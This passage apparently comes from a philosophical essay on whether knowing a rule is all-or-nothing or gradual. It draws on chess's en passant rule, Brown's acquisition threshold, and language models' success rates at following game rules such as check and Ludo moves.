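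This is plausible for a single simple rule, but chess has many rules, and a player can know some without knowing others. A beginner who has never heard of en passant still knows most of the rules, and it would be misleading to give her the same verdict as someone who has never seen a chessboard. A player can also know only part of a complicated rule. Another beginner might know that a pawn can capture en passant without knowing that the capture is legal only immediately after the other pawn's two-square advance. A defender of the all-or-nothing view can answer that a player either knows each part or does not. That preserves the view for each part, but it makes the verdict on chess as a whole a count of the parts the player knows.

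If a learner either has a rule or lacks it, its success rate on that rule should usually be close to perfect or close to that of a player who doesn't know the rule. If learning comes in degrees, many success rates should fall in between and rise gradually with training. Brown's criterion is some evidence for gradual learning, since he would hardly have needed a 90% threshold if children went overnight from never using a form to always using it.

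Nearly all of Qwen-Plus's errors in Ludo were overshoots, which suggests that it had several of the rules and lacked one. It is harder to say whether GPT-5 had or lacked the rule about check, because its success rate on random boards was well short of perfect but far above that of a player who ignored check. A defender of the all-or-nothing view can say that GPT-5 had the rule but applied it less reliably on strange boards, while someone who thinks that learning comes in degrees can say that it had learned the rule better for ordinary boards than for strange ones. Both would predict the same moves on those boards, so for anyone deciding whether to use the model, its success rate on each kind of board matters more than which description is right.
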